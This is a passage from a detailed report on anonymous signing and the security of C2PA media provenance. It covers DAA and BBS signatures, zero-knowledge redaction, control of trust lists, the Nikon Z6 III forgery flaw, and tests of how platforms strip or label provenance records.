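To sign, they prove that they know *f*, *A*, *e* and *v* for which both of these hold:

Aᵉ · Rᶠ · Sᵛ ≡ Z (mod n)

N ≡ ζᶠ (mod Γ)

The first equation shows that the issuer certified *f*. The issuer would recognise *A*, so before each signature the computer replaces it with *A′* = *A* · *S*^(−*w*), where *w* is random, and replaces *v* with *v* + *ew*. The two changes cancel out, so the equation still holds, but *A′* looks random even to the issuer. DAA's issuer therefore couldn't match a signature to a chip even if it kept every record, so privacy doesn't depend on the issuer promising not to look, as it does with the Pixel.

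The second equation produces a pseudonym, *N*. The base ζ can be random, or the software can compute it from a "base name" such as the name of a website. The modulus Γ is another public number. In the toy example, a secret of 7 gives the pseudonym 13 with base 2 (2⁷ mod 23) and the pseudonym 2 with base 3 (3⁷ mod 23). With full-sized numbers, an observer can't tell that the two pseudonyms share a secret. Mara could use one base name for a long documentary project, so that readers can link its pictures, and a random base for the protest picture.

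*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) lists this user-controlled linkability among the properties DAA should have. But someone has to decide which base names are acceptable. If a social network accepted only signatures made with its own permanent base name, it would have a lasting pseudonym for every photographer who uploaded pictures.

The pseudonym also lets anyone detect signatures made with a leaked key. If somebody extracts *f* from a chip and publishes it, anyone can compute ζᶠ for a signature and check whether it matches *N*. A government that seizes Mara's camera can use the same test if it can extract *f*. It can then check every published picture and find hers, including those she signed with random bases. Someone with a large quantum computer could also calculate *f* from a pseudonym and link old pictures without having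 the camera.

DAA's history shows why a mathematical proof alone is not enough reason to trust a method. When Smyth and colleagues modelled the original protocol and examined it with automated software, they found a flaw that let even a passive eavesdropper violate users' privacy. They published a fix and showed that the revised protocol met their definition of privacy. They also cite estimates that over 500 million computers contained a version of the chip that had to support DAA, but that owners had switched on only 5% of these chips.

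With the number sizes Camenisch suggests, each of the original signatures takes about 1.2 kilobytes, which is fairly large for a signature but small next to a photograph. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) uses elliptic curves to make the keys and signatures much shorter.

Neither version protects owners from their own devices. Camenisch notes that corrupted software on the computer can always break anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. A camera's software could likewise put a serial number next to an anonymous signature.

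### BBS signatures and selective disclosure

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, let someone reveal part of a signed credential and hide the rest. Suppose the news agency signs a credential that lists Mara's name, employer, role and country, along with the credential's expiry date. She can attach a proof to a picture, revealing only her employer and the expiry date and showing that the agency signed both.

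Call the attributes *m₁* to *m_L* and the issuer's secret key *x*. The issuer's signature is a pair (*A*, *e*) that satisfies

A^(x+e) = g · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · … · h_L^m_L

where *g* and the *h* values are public. Mara reveals some of the attributes and proves that she knows *A*, *e* and the remaining attributes that make the equation true. Verifiers don't know *x*, but an operation called a pairing lets them check the relation using the issuer's public key.

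According to *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, a proof reveals nothing about the hidden attributes or the signature. The agency therefore can't recognise the credential it issued. BBS also protects Mara better than DAA if someone later seizes her camera, because an old proof could equally have come from any credential with the same revealed attributes.

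Those attributes can still identify her. If the agency gives each photographer a different expiry date, revealing that date is as bad as revealing a name, so all 500 photographers should have the same date.

Plain BBS has no pseudonyms, so nobody can tell when one person is signing too often. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) proposes an extension for verifiers that need to recognise a returning holder. Kalos also describes a blind version of BBS, in which the issuer signs the holder's secret attributes without seeing them. Together these could give BBS something like DAA's chosen pseudonyms.

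Paquin has built a BBS prototype in which a demonstration issuer signs a toy credential and the holder ties a proof to the hash of a C2PA file. This proof can't serve as the main signature under the current standard, which accepts only X.509 certificates for that purpose. C2PA would have to define a form of X.509 certificate that supports BBS, or let signers use other types of credential to sign a manifest directly.

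### Proofs about ordinary certificates

Paquin's other prototype leaves existing cameras and certificate authorities as they are. Mara's camera signs the picture in the usual way. Before publication, software removes the signature and certificate and puts in a proof that they existed. The public inputs are the picture's signed claim *m*, the authority's public key *pk*_CA and a time *T*. The prover shows that they know a certificate and a signature *s* such that:

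Verify(pk_CA, certificate contents, authority's signature) = yes

Verify(public key in the certificate, m, s) = yes

certificate valid at time T

The proof leaves out the certificate's serial number, public key, validity dates and issuer's signature, so even the authority can't tell which of its certificates Mara used. She can name the authority or show only that it belongs to a trusted group. If three authorities had each certified a million cameras, hiding which authority certified hers would triple the number of possible signers, adding about 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

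This is probably the best method for the newsroom with a confidential source. The newsroom itself can convert the source's signed video, and readers can then check for themselves that an approved device signed the original. The newsroom still has the original and must protect or delete it. A copy of the manifest in a repository could also expose the certificate.

Paquin calls the method "very promising" because authorities would not need new kinds of keys. In his comparison, he rates it as only partly supported by the current standard. The camera's signature complies with the standard, but the anonymous version uses a non-standard signature type and a custom assertion that today's checking tools can't process.

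*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs are too demanding for a battery-powered camera that has to respond within milliseconds. It proposes splitting the system among several parties, with encrypted tokens and groups of cameras that are hard to tell apart, so that the manufacturer can confirm that a camera is genuine without tracking its owner. The objection is reasonable for proofs made at the moment of capture, but it doesn't apply to Paquin's method, because a laptop can make the proof hours later.

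Software developers face a similar choice between privacy and convenient signing. *Speranza* (Merrill, Newman and colleagues, 2023) keeps an automated certificate authority but hides the developer's identity from users in a sealed value called a commitment. The developer proves that the sealed identity belongs to someone authorised to sign.

### Hiding part of a picture or its record

An anonymous signature does little to protect Mara if the picture or the manifest identifies her. But if she redacts the location, readers have no evidence of where she took the picture, and if she crops the picture, they have to trust the editing program's record of the change.

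Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, solve the cropping problem with a proof about the edit. If *w* is the original picture, *x* the published one and *f* the edit, the prover shows that they know *w* and a signature *s* such that:

f(w) = x and Verify(vk, w, s) = yes

Here *vk* is the camera's public key. Readers learn that *x* is a crop of a signed original but learn nothing about the part the editor cut off. They don't have to trust the editor or the editing program.

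Earlier systems could do this only for small pictures. The hardest part is proving that a program hashed the entire original correctly, and proving this for SHA-256 takes far too much computation when the picture is 90 megabytes. VerITAS therefore requires the camera to use a different hash, which existing signing cameras don't have. Even with this hash, making the proof takes just under an hour and costs about $2.42 in rented computing. If the signer is a powerful server, such as an AI company's, it can do more work when signing, and making the proof then takes less than five minutes and costs about $0.09. Readers can check either proof in a browser in about two seconds.

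VerITAS also needed between 75 and 120 gigabytes of memory. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) changed the underlying mathematics and produced a proof for a cropped 33-megapixel picture on a laptop in 6.6 minutes, using 27 gigabytes. The paper also identified a privacy leak in how VerITAS proves that someone correctly converted a picture to black and white. VerITAS publishes the rounding error for each pixel, and a reader might use those errors to closely reconstruct the original. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors hidden and proves only that they are small.

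Neither system hides the signer by itself, because *vk* is public. If every camera has its own key, the proof identifies the camera as surely as an ordinary signature does. Mara would have to combine either system with one of the anonymous methods.

In August 2026, Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applied a similar idea to the manifest. Their software reads the location that the camera signed, makes a proof of some less revealing fact about it, deletes the exact location and adds the proof in a new manifest. The original claim keeps the hash of the deleted assertion. For a hidden location *V*, a random number *r* and a public condition *P*, the prover shows that they know *V* and *r* such that:

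C = commit(V, r) and P(V) is true

The commitment *C* is a value that fixes *V* without revealing it. The condition might be "within 50 kilometres of the capital", which gives readers useful evidence about the picture but doesn't lead the police to a particular street. This protects Mara as much as rounding her location would, and readers don't have to trust her to round it correctly.

Calculating distances on a globe requires sines and cosines, which take a lot of computation inside a proof, so Awan and Collomosse approximated them with polynomials. At city scale, 99% of the errors were below 36 metres, and at country scale below about 1.1 kilometres. A laptop took an average of 0.64 seconds to make a proof and 0.22 seconds to check one. Each proof is 768 bytes. The proofs are fast and small enough for everyday use, although a checking tool would need an update to read the new assertion.

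The design has a gap that a dishonest redactor could exploit. The relation above shows that the location inside *C* meets the condition, but not that *C* contains the location the camera signed. The proof could connect the two by recomputing the surviving hash, but one run of SHA-256 usually needs tens of thousands of arithmetic constraints, and the location proof has only 334. The camera could close the gap by signing *C* when it takes the picture.

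The surviving hash can also put Mara at risk. A city 20 kilometres across has only about four million positions at 10-metre spacing. If the rest of the deleted assertion is predictable, an attacker can hash it with each position in seconds and see which one matches. Software can prevent this by adding random data to the assertion before hashing it.

Awan and Collomosse also warn that repeated questions can reveal a hidden location. If a service will prove any statement about the location, an attacker can keep asking whether the picture was taken within a certain distance of different places. About 20 well-chosen questions would narrow the location from a circle with a radius of 500 kilometres to an area of one square kilometre. Mara should therefore publish one proof and answer no further questions.

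### Stopping abuse without knowing who did it

If the agency uses a method with no opener, it can't tell from the signature which of its photographers signed a staged picture. It can block a key that somebody has published, but a photographer who misuses a key in secret can carry on.

Anonymity also makes it harder to catch people lending their credentials. Camenisch (2004), in *Protecting (Anonymous) Credentials with the Trusted Computing Group's Trusted Platform Modules V1.2*, points out that a service can sometimes spot a shared credential because it is used too often, but not if the credential is anonymous. Keeping the credential's secret inside a security chip makes it hard to copy, but a photographer can still lend someone the camera that contains the chip.

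DAA's pseudonyms offer a partial remedy. If the agency requires a new base name each day, it can see that one unnamed member has signed 3,000 pictures since midnight and refuse more. However, anyone can then link a photographer's pictures from the same day.

A better remedy for the staged picture is to block whoever signed it without identifying them. Brickell and Jiangtao Li added this ability to Enhanced Privacy ID, a later scheme related to DAA that Intel adopted for its chips. The agency puts the offending signature on a public list, and every new signature must include a proof that its key did not produce any signature on the list. The proofs grow with the list, so this works best if abuse is rare. The agency would also have to resist pressure to list the signature on a genuine picture that embarrasses a government, since that would block the photographer from signing new pictures.

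Even this doesn't provide redress. Nobody loses their job over the staged picture, and a person it defamed can sue the agency but not the photographer. An opener could identify that photographer, but a court or a government could also force the opener to identify the photographer who filmed the police, and cryptography offers no way to distinguish a justified demand from an unjust one.

Whether to have an opener should depend on what signers have to fear. An insurer that accepts signed photographs of damaged cars can reasonably insist on one, as long as it tells customers. An agency with photographers under hostile governments should do without one and vet its members carefully before they join. It must also accept that it will sometimes be unable to identify who took a picture it has to apologise for.

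A misused key can be hard to exclude even when its certificate is identifiable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that C2PA-conforming tools accepted manifests signed with certificates already known to be compromised.

The table compares the methods, assuming that the picture and the rest of the manifest give nothing away.

| Method | Can the public link two files? | Can the issuer identify or link the signer? | Main cost | Fits the current C2PA standard? |
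|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes, if the signer reuses it | There is no issuer | Proves no membership, and tools don't trust it | Yes |
| One certificate per file | No | Yes, if it keeps records | 100 million certificates a day in the example | Yes |
| Group signature | No | Only if it holds the opening key | Guarding that key for as long as the pictures exist | No |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Only if they share a base name | No, unless it obtains the chip's secret | New signing hardware or software | No |
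| BBS signature | No, unless revealed attributes are distinctive | No, with the same exception | A new type of credential | No |
| Proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Extra processing before publication | Partly; the camera's signature fits, but current tools can't check the proof |

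## Who controls the signing keys

Mara's anonymous signature is useful only if readers' checking tools accept it, and neither she nor the cryptographers decide whether they do. Most of the private methods would need a new signature or certificate format in the C2PA standard, and then an issuer on C2PA's trust list. Ordinary signatures also depend on a chain of organisations, each of which can withhold something the next one needs.

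### From the steering committee to the photographer

C2PA's steering committee is at the top of the chain. The project's *Membership* page lists the committee's 11 members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. They manage the project's legal and financial affairs and approve specifications for publication. Seats are by invitation. According to a 2025 introductory presentation from C2PA, a seat cost $27,000 on top of a separate Linux Foundation membership, though non-profits could pay less. General membership cost $5,000, and contributors could join for free.

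Many of these companies have a commercial interest in the rules. Sony co-chairs C2PA and sells photographers a signing service, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Google and OpenAI make AI generators, while Meta and TikTok run platforms that decide how to treat signed files. It makes sense for companies that build signing tools to help write the standard, but the BBC is the only news publisher on the committee, and no photographers' association or human rights group has a seat.

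The committee oversees the conformance programme, which decides whose products can get trusted certificates. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk on the programme's structure by Scott Perry, a governance consultant who worked on it. A task force runs the programme, and certificate authorities and the makers of signing and checking tools sign legal agreements with C2PA that provide for mediation and dispute resolution. Perry explained that C2PA had published a specification but could not control how people used it.

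A company that wants approval for a signing product must describe its security, including how it creates and stores keys. If C2PA accepts the product, it goes on a public list, and a certificate authority may then issue certificates for it. The authorities set their own fees. Companies don't have to join C2PA to apply, according to C2PA's *FAQs*.

The signing key is usually stored in a camera or phone, or on a company's server. A publisher can also pay for a service that holds the key and signs files on its behalf. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) describes one such service from the certificate authority DigiCert. DigiCert keeps the keys, and customers upload files and get them back signed. This saves a small newsroom a lot of work, but DigiCert receives the file and the customer's account number before publication, so an editor with a confidential source has reason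 to be cautious about using it.

One company can fill several roles in the chain. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates for two Canon cameras, applies time-stamps and checks the resulting records. Google both attests to Pixel phones and issues their certificates.

| | Can grant | Can refuse | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | A place in the standard for a new kind of signature | That place, or a seat on the committee | Support for an old format or trust list |
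| Conformance task force | Approval of a product or certificate authority | An application | The approval |
| Certificate authority | Certificates for approved products | Anyone without an approved product | A certificate, by revoking it |
| Product maker | A signing feature | Particular users, models or countries | The feature, by suspending the service |
| Device or signing server | A signature | A request that fails its checks | Nothing already published |
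| User | Permission to sign, if the tool asks | Signing, if the tool asks | Nothing already published |

### What changed in January 2026

Until the end of 2025, almost anyone could get a recognised key. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to have it added to an interim trust list. The simplest and cheapest suitable certificate was one meant for signing email. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, a report from an industry summit in April 2026, says joining the list took little more than emailing in the certificate.

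C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. The official list that replaced it names certificate authorities, which may issue trusted certificates only to approved products. Old certificates work until they expire. Checking tools may still consult the frozen list, but they must distinguish its signers from those on the official list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

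SSL.com joined the official list of authorities in September 2025 (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025). DigiCert (2025) says it was among the first to join, and Irdeto (2026), a video security company, announced its approval in April 2026. C2PA lists the current authorities and approved products in a searchable registry called the Conformance Explorer.

Perry said that applicants for approval would at first assess themselves, because C2PA had no mechanism yet to hold them to the specification, and that independent assessment would come later. Wondrasek (2026), in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, therefore overstates the scrutiny involved by saying that every product on the list has been independently verified. In Digimarc's 2026 webinar *Beyond the spec*, Dom Guinard of SSL.com said that the people running the programme were trying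 to strengthen it, potentially with audits similar to those of web certificate authorities.

### Two levels of assurance

Each new certificate states an assurance level, which indicates how confident C2PA is that the product signs only what its maker intended. C2PA planned four levels but started with two. Level 2, the higher, relies more on protected hardware. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The same post names a Google employee as one of the task force's three co-chairs. That is a good reason to want outside assessors, though it doesn't suggest that the Pixel was assessed leniently.

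Each product has a maximum security level, but an individual copy can get a lower one. Before issuing a certificate, an authority may ask the device for fresh attestation. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing environment is, including for devices that sign offline. The report recommends showing records from offline devices in checking tools, while exploring ways to keep readers from relying too heavily on signatures with a low security level.

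Assurance levels are a problem for people with modified phones. Google's authority issues certificates only to phones running a certified version of Android, so a Pixel owner who installs a different operating system gets none. Some people replace the operating system because they fear surveillance. A lower-level certificate would be fairer, since it would not shut these owners out but would still show readers that the phone's software could have interfered. The rules on levels seem to leave room for this, but the phone's maker would have to offer it.

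Open-source developers face a different obstacle because a certificate covers one product with known protections, and anyone can change open-source software. Anyone can also use C2PA's specification and code to produce a correctly formed signature without paying a licence fee. But if a developer put a trusted key in a program that anyone could download, a forger could extract the key. The developer can instead run the program on a server and guard the key there, but then users depend on that server.

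*Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) shows what this means for a small website. Pagano helps maintain a free add-on for the website system Drupal that signs the resized pictures a site serves. In an October 2026 test, Pagano uploaded a ChatGPT picture with OpenAI's signature. Resizing the picture broke the signature's link to the file, so the add-on signed the new copy with the site's certificate and kept OpenAI's record as an ingredient. The process worked, but other tools will trust the site's signature only if its certificate comes from an authority on the trust list. Without such a certificate, even a careful small publisher can turn a picture from a trusted signer into one from an unknown signer by resizing it.

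SSL.com offers small companies one free certificate, but only for an approved product. According to Kaptur, the conformance programme's plans for 2026 include support for a model signing tool, meant to save publishers from each having to build their own. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, calls this a "minimal generator product".

An individual has fewer options. Certificates go only to products, so Mara can't apply for one as a photographer. If she writes her own signing program, she has to submit it as a product, with a security plan and a legal agreement. Otherwise she can use someone else's approved tool or sign with a key that readers' tools don't recognise.

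### Forgers at an open gate

The case for restricting the list is that an open one would let forgers get trusted certificates. A forger with a certificate in the name of a camera could sign an AI-generated picture as a photograph, and every checking tool would accept it. Guinard said the interim list had drawn this criticism because people could pretend to be a certain tool or organisation. Revoking a forger's certificate would not help much if the forger could quickly buy another.

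A gatekeeper can also protect users from tools that reveal their identity. Kaptur says the programme restricts what metadata an approved product may sign automatically. This could prevent the export setting that exposed WITNESS's fictional filmmaker. With an open list, C2PA could not penalise a company that signed people's names by default.

The argument against this system is that a few organisations decide whose evidence looks credible. A company could lose trusted status because it missed a new requirement, or because a government put pressure on C2PA or on the company's certificate authority. That would hurt its users even if every picture they had signed was honest. The dispute procedure offers some protection, but it is for companies with C2PA agreements, and a photographer whose camera loses its approval has no such agreement.

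Gatekeeping is much easier to justify for some claims than others. A claim that a picture came straight from a camera's sensor is reliable only if the camera is secure, so somebody should examine the camera. But a pseudonymous artist who has signed 40 works with one key is claiming only to be the same person as before. Readers can check this themselves, so the artist would not need an approved product or an authority's permission. A checking tool could show "unknown signer, same key as 40 earlier works" instead of a bare warning.

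Restricting the list is also hard to defend if the restrictions don't keep out insecure products. Under self-assessment, a dishonest or careless company with a legal department may get onto the list more easily than an honest volunteer. C2PA could reduce both problems by testing products itself and publishing its reasons when it refuses or removes one.

### Lists that other people keep

IPTC runs a separate list for news organisations, the Origin Verified News Publisher List. It adds a publisher's certificate after approving the publisher. The list includes Agence France-Presse and the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and IPTC later added France Télévisions and Ireland's RTÉ. IPTC accepts any organisational certificate that meets C2PA's format rules. The list confirms the signer's identity but not the accuracy of its reporting.

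This suits photographers who work for a newsroom, because the newsroom can vouch for a picture without naming them in the file. A framework that broadcasters presented at the April summit recommends adding the newsroom's signature at publication, after an editor has had a chance to remove anything dangerous. But the programme is for broadcast, print and digital publishers, so a freelancer or a witness with a phone has to find a publisher willing to sign. IPTC acknowledges that its requirements are "potentially restrictive" while it limits the number of participants in the early phase.

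A local trust list goes further by letting the people who check files choose whom to trust. According to C2PA's security guidance, anyone can add authorities to the trust list for a customised system. For example, a human rights court could accept keys from field investigators it had trained, and the software on Pagano's website can be set to trust the site's own certificate.

Paquin has proposed publishing lists of signers as simple files that point to each signer's current keys, so that a signer can change keys without waiting for a new list. He cites a similar public directory of more than 600 issuers of Covid vaccination records, which its maintainers check daily with automated scripts.

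Local lists weaken C2PA's control, but its own list keeps an advantage because every conforming tool must consult it and most readers will never add another. A local list can also endanger the people on it. A public list of an organisation's investigators, each with their own key, would help anyone hunting them, so the organisation should instead list one shared key or a group signature's public key.

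### The Nikon that signed a fake

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a software update. Adam Horshack, a photographer who investigates camera software, soon found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. In one demonstration it signed an AI-generated picture, and the signature was valid because it came from a real camera with a real certificate.

Horshack faked Content Credentials without breaking any cryptographic standards, by exploiting a weakness in how the camera decided what to sign. This contradicts the claim in C2PA's FAQs that faking Content Credentials is infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. No signature method can correct for a weakness in how the camera decides what to sign.

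Nikon suspended the service, apologised and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Wondrasek reports that Nikon had not restored the service by early 2026.

The suspension stopped only new cameras from getting certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that a camera with a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which would delete the certificate. Deletion would therefore take the ability to sign from honest photographers who followed Nikon's instructions, but not from forgers who stayed offline.

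Online checking tools went on accepting the forger's fake after Nikon revoked its certificates. C2PA's free code could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but the tools didn't do so by default, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also reports. Nikon had no way to make others run that check.

Revoking everything also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong, because a strict tool would reject their pictures along with the fake. Time-stamps could keep pictures valid if they were signed before the flaw became known, but the forger may have signed before then too. Wondrasek also reports that most signing cameras don't add time-stamps.

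### What the security analysis tested and found

The Nikon fake is one of the main examples in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which Golaszewski and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in June. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is from the US National Security Agency. They call their work the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA.

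They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several widely used checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme. They later extended their conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, which involves describing each protocol as an exact series of messages and using software to search for ways an attacker could leave the two sides with different information.

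The researchers judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it met none of them. By their reading, only two of these are C2PA's own goals: tools should be able to detect changes to the signed claim and to the parts of the file the signature covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the time-stamp, tools with the same specification version and trust lists should give the same result, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

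C2PA never promised three of the goals, so that verdict is less harsh than it sounds. But the finding on revocation undermines all the goals. Conforming tools don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, so a forger with a stolen key can sign anything. More than six months after Nikon revoked the test camera's certificate, Adobe's checking tool still reported the fake's signature as valid. Verifieddit, another conforming tool, reported it as invalid, but neither tool reported the revocation.

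The formal analysis found that time-stamps can be replaced. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can remove it and get a new one for the same signature. Checking tools will then display the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamp authority certifies only the present moment, so a replacement would normally make a file look newer. Someone could use this to pass off footage of a year-old riot as recent. The researchers suggest putting time-stamped statements inside the signed data, where nobody could replace them without invalidating the signature.

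Another weakness is that C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS location. The team changed the location in a Pixel picture, and a conforming tool called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. A reader would reasonably assume that the phone had signed that location.

Tools also gave contradictory results about whether AI had generated the same file. The researchers attribute this to missing information, such as the specification version, loose rules, and a certification process that doesn't examine source code. They say the certification programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves and sets no security requirements for checking tools. The programme does set security requirements for signing tools, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains, so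 the paper's remark that certification has no "defined requirements" is too broad.

Some signed files stopped verifying even though nobody had changed them. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. C2PA promises that files signed while an interim certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules, but a tool can apply those rules only if it can establish when the files were signed.

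C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, published the same month as the study, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Version 2.5 followed in October, after the study's last revision.

The researchers want compulsory revocation checks, secure time-stamps, protection for the whole file, consistent tools and independent audits. These demands are sensible, and the Nikon case alone justifies compulsory revocation checks. The study doesn't show how often people exploit the flaws, but a newsroom or court has to worry about even a single forger exploiting them.

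### Privacy was part of the reason

Two of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect people. C2PA made revocation checks optional because they can reveal who is looking at what. It permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a tool sends the issuer's server a query about one certificate. An editor who checks a leaked video this way leaves a trace on the server, as with a repository look-up. If each camera has its own certificate, the issuer can tell whose footage the newsroom has.

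C2PA lets the signing tool get the certificate's status when it signs and store it in the manifest, so that readers don't have to contact anyone to check it. But the stored status can't reveal a later revocation. If a forger signed a fake in September, the manifest would contain a genuine record that the certificate was good, and that record would stay the same after Nikon revoked the certificate in November.

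Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA could have both security and privacy by using certificate revocation lists, which it currently forbids. The issuer publishes a list of every certificate it has revoked, and a checking tool downloads the whole list and searches it locally. The issuer learns that somebody downloaded the list but not which file they were checking. At about 40 bytes an entry, a list of 100,000 revoked camera certificates would be 4 megabytes, which the tool could easily download each day.

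The concern about readers' privacy is justified. Let's Encrypt, which issues web certificates, set a precedent in 2025 when it shut down its OCSP service, citing privacy. It now relies on revocation lists. C2PA has no good privacy reason to forbid revocation lists, since they are the more private method.

The researchers are also right about location. C2PA allows exclusions so that somebody can remove a location without breaking the signature, but removing a location is different from inserting a false one. They propose additional signatures so that, for example, the phone could sign the picture without its location, then separately sign the location together with the picture's hash. Mara could delete the location and the second signature before publishing. If someone else inserted a false location, it would have no signature, and the checking tool could flag it. Until phones do this, checking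 tools should at least label unsigned data as unsigned.

The claim that both aims can be met is weaker for people who sign. Suppose police seize Mara's phone, which used a new certificate for every picture, and she asks the issuer to revoke all the certificates. At 10 pictures a day, a year's work would add 3,650 entries to the public revocation list, probably all with the same date. Anyone could then see that those pictures came from one phone, including the landscape she had published under her own name. The issuer could add the entries gradually and mix them with others, but the police could use the phone in the meantime. An issuer that had followed a strict no-logging rule couldn't find her certificates to revoke them.

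Revoking the certificates of every phone of one model would avoid singling anyone out, but for 10 million phones, the list of a year's certificates would take up 1.46 terabytes. The issuer could instead revoke the higher certificate it used to sign them all, which takes one entry but also invalidates every genuine picture signed under it.

Stopping future signatures is much easier. If an issuer learns that one version of a phone's software can sign fakes, it can refuse new certificates to every phone running that version, without knowing who owns them. If each phone holds only a few days' supply of certificates, a forger who stays offline will soon run out. This would limit the damage in a case like Nikon's without identifying any photographer, although the signatures on existing fakes would remain valid.

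Paquin's method for the newsroom with a confidential source makes late revocation harder still. The published proof leaves out the certificate's serial number, so readers cannot look it up on a revocation list. The proof could also show that the certificate was not on the list on the day of publication, but if the issuer revoked the certificate a month later, readers could not tell. The newsroom could make a new proof against the latest list only if it had kept the source's original file, which it may have deleted to protect the source.

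## How easily provenance is removed or falsified

A newsroom protecting a confidential source removes the camera's signature on purpose. Many other files lose their provenance records by accident when somebody saves, converts or posts them. A deceiver can also strip a record or attach a false one. Better software can prevent much of the accidental loss, but it does less to stop deliberate removal or falsification. It could even make false records more dangerous, because people who see accurate records every day will learn to trust them.

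### Records lost by accident

How a person saves a file can decide whether it keeps its provenance record. In a quick test for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a video from OpenAI's generator Sora kept its Content Credentials when the writer used the site's download button but lost them when the writer right-clicked and chose "Save as". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that taking a screenshot or converting the file can also remove the manifest. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, therefore warns that an OpenAI model may have made a file even if the company's checking tool finds nothing in it.

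Social media platforms remove records on a much larger scale. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes posting one Sora video to eight major platforms in October. None kept the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

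That was a single video, but around the same time Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, so a lack of cooperation between companies can't fully explain the missing labels.

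Indicator ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that labelling depended on the generator, the platform and the device that uploaded the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI's models, which suggests that labelling can work when both the generator and the platform support it.

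In the most recent test, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools on 21 September and checked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable sign of their AI origin. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, which received only the eight videos, labelled 5.

| Test | Material | Platforms | Labelled as AI or synthetic |
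|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video, posted 8 times | Eight major platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (15 of 105) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 (61%) |

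Labelling seems to be improving, but the testers used different tools and platforms, so the last column can't be read as a steady increase. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% in six months is probably partly due to the different mix of files.

A platform can also read a record, show a label and then delete the record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were missing. A labelled video saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore have no manifest. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a new record to match its label.

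### How well watermarks survive

The signals that survived that test were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can detect. Both companies now use SynthID, a watermark Google developed. OpenAI announced it for images in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

In Google's own tests, reported in *SynthID-Image* (2025), a detector found one version of the watermark in over 99% of marked images after worst-case alterations, and in over 98% after several alterations in combination. The detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images. At this setting, a platform that checked 100 million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them as AI-made. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the marked images.

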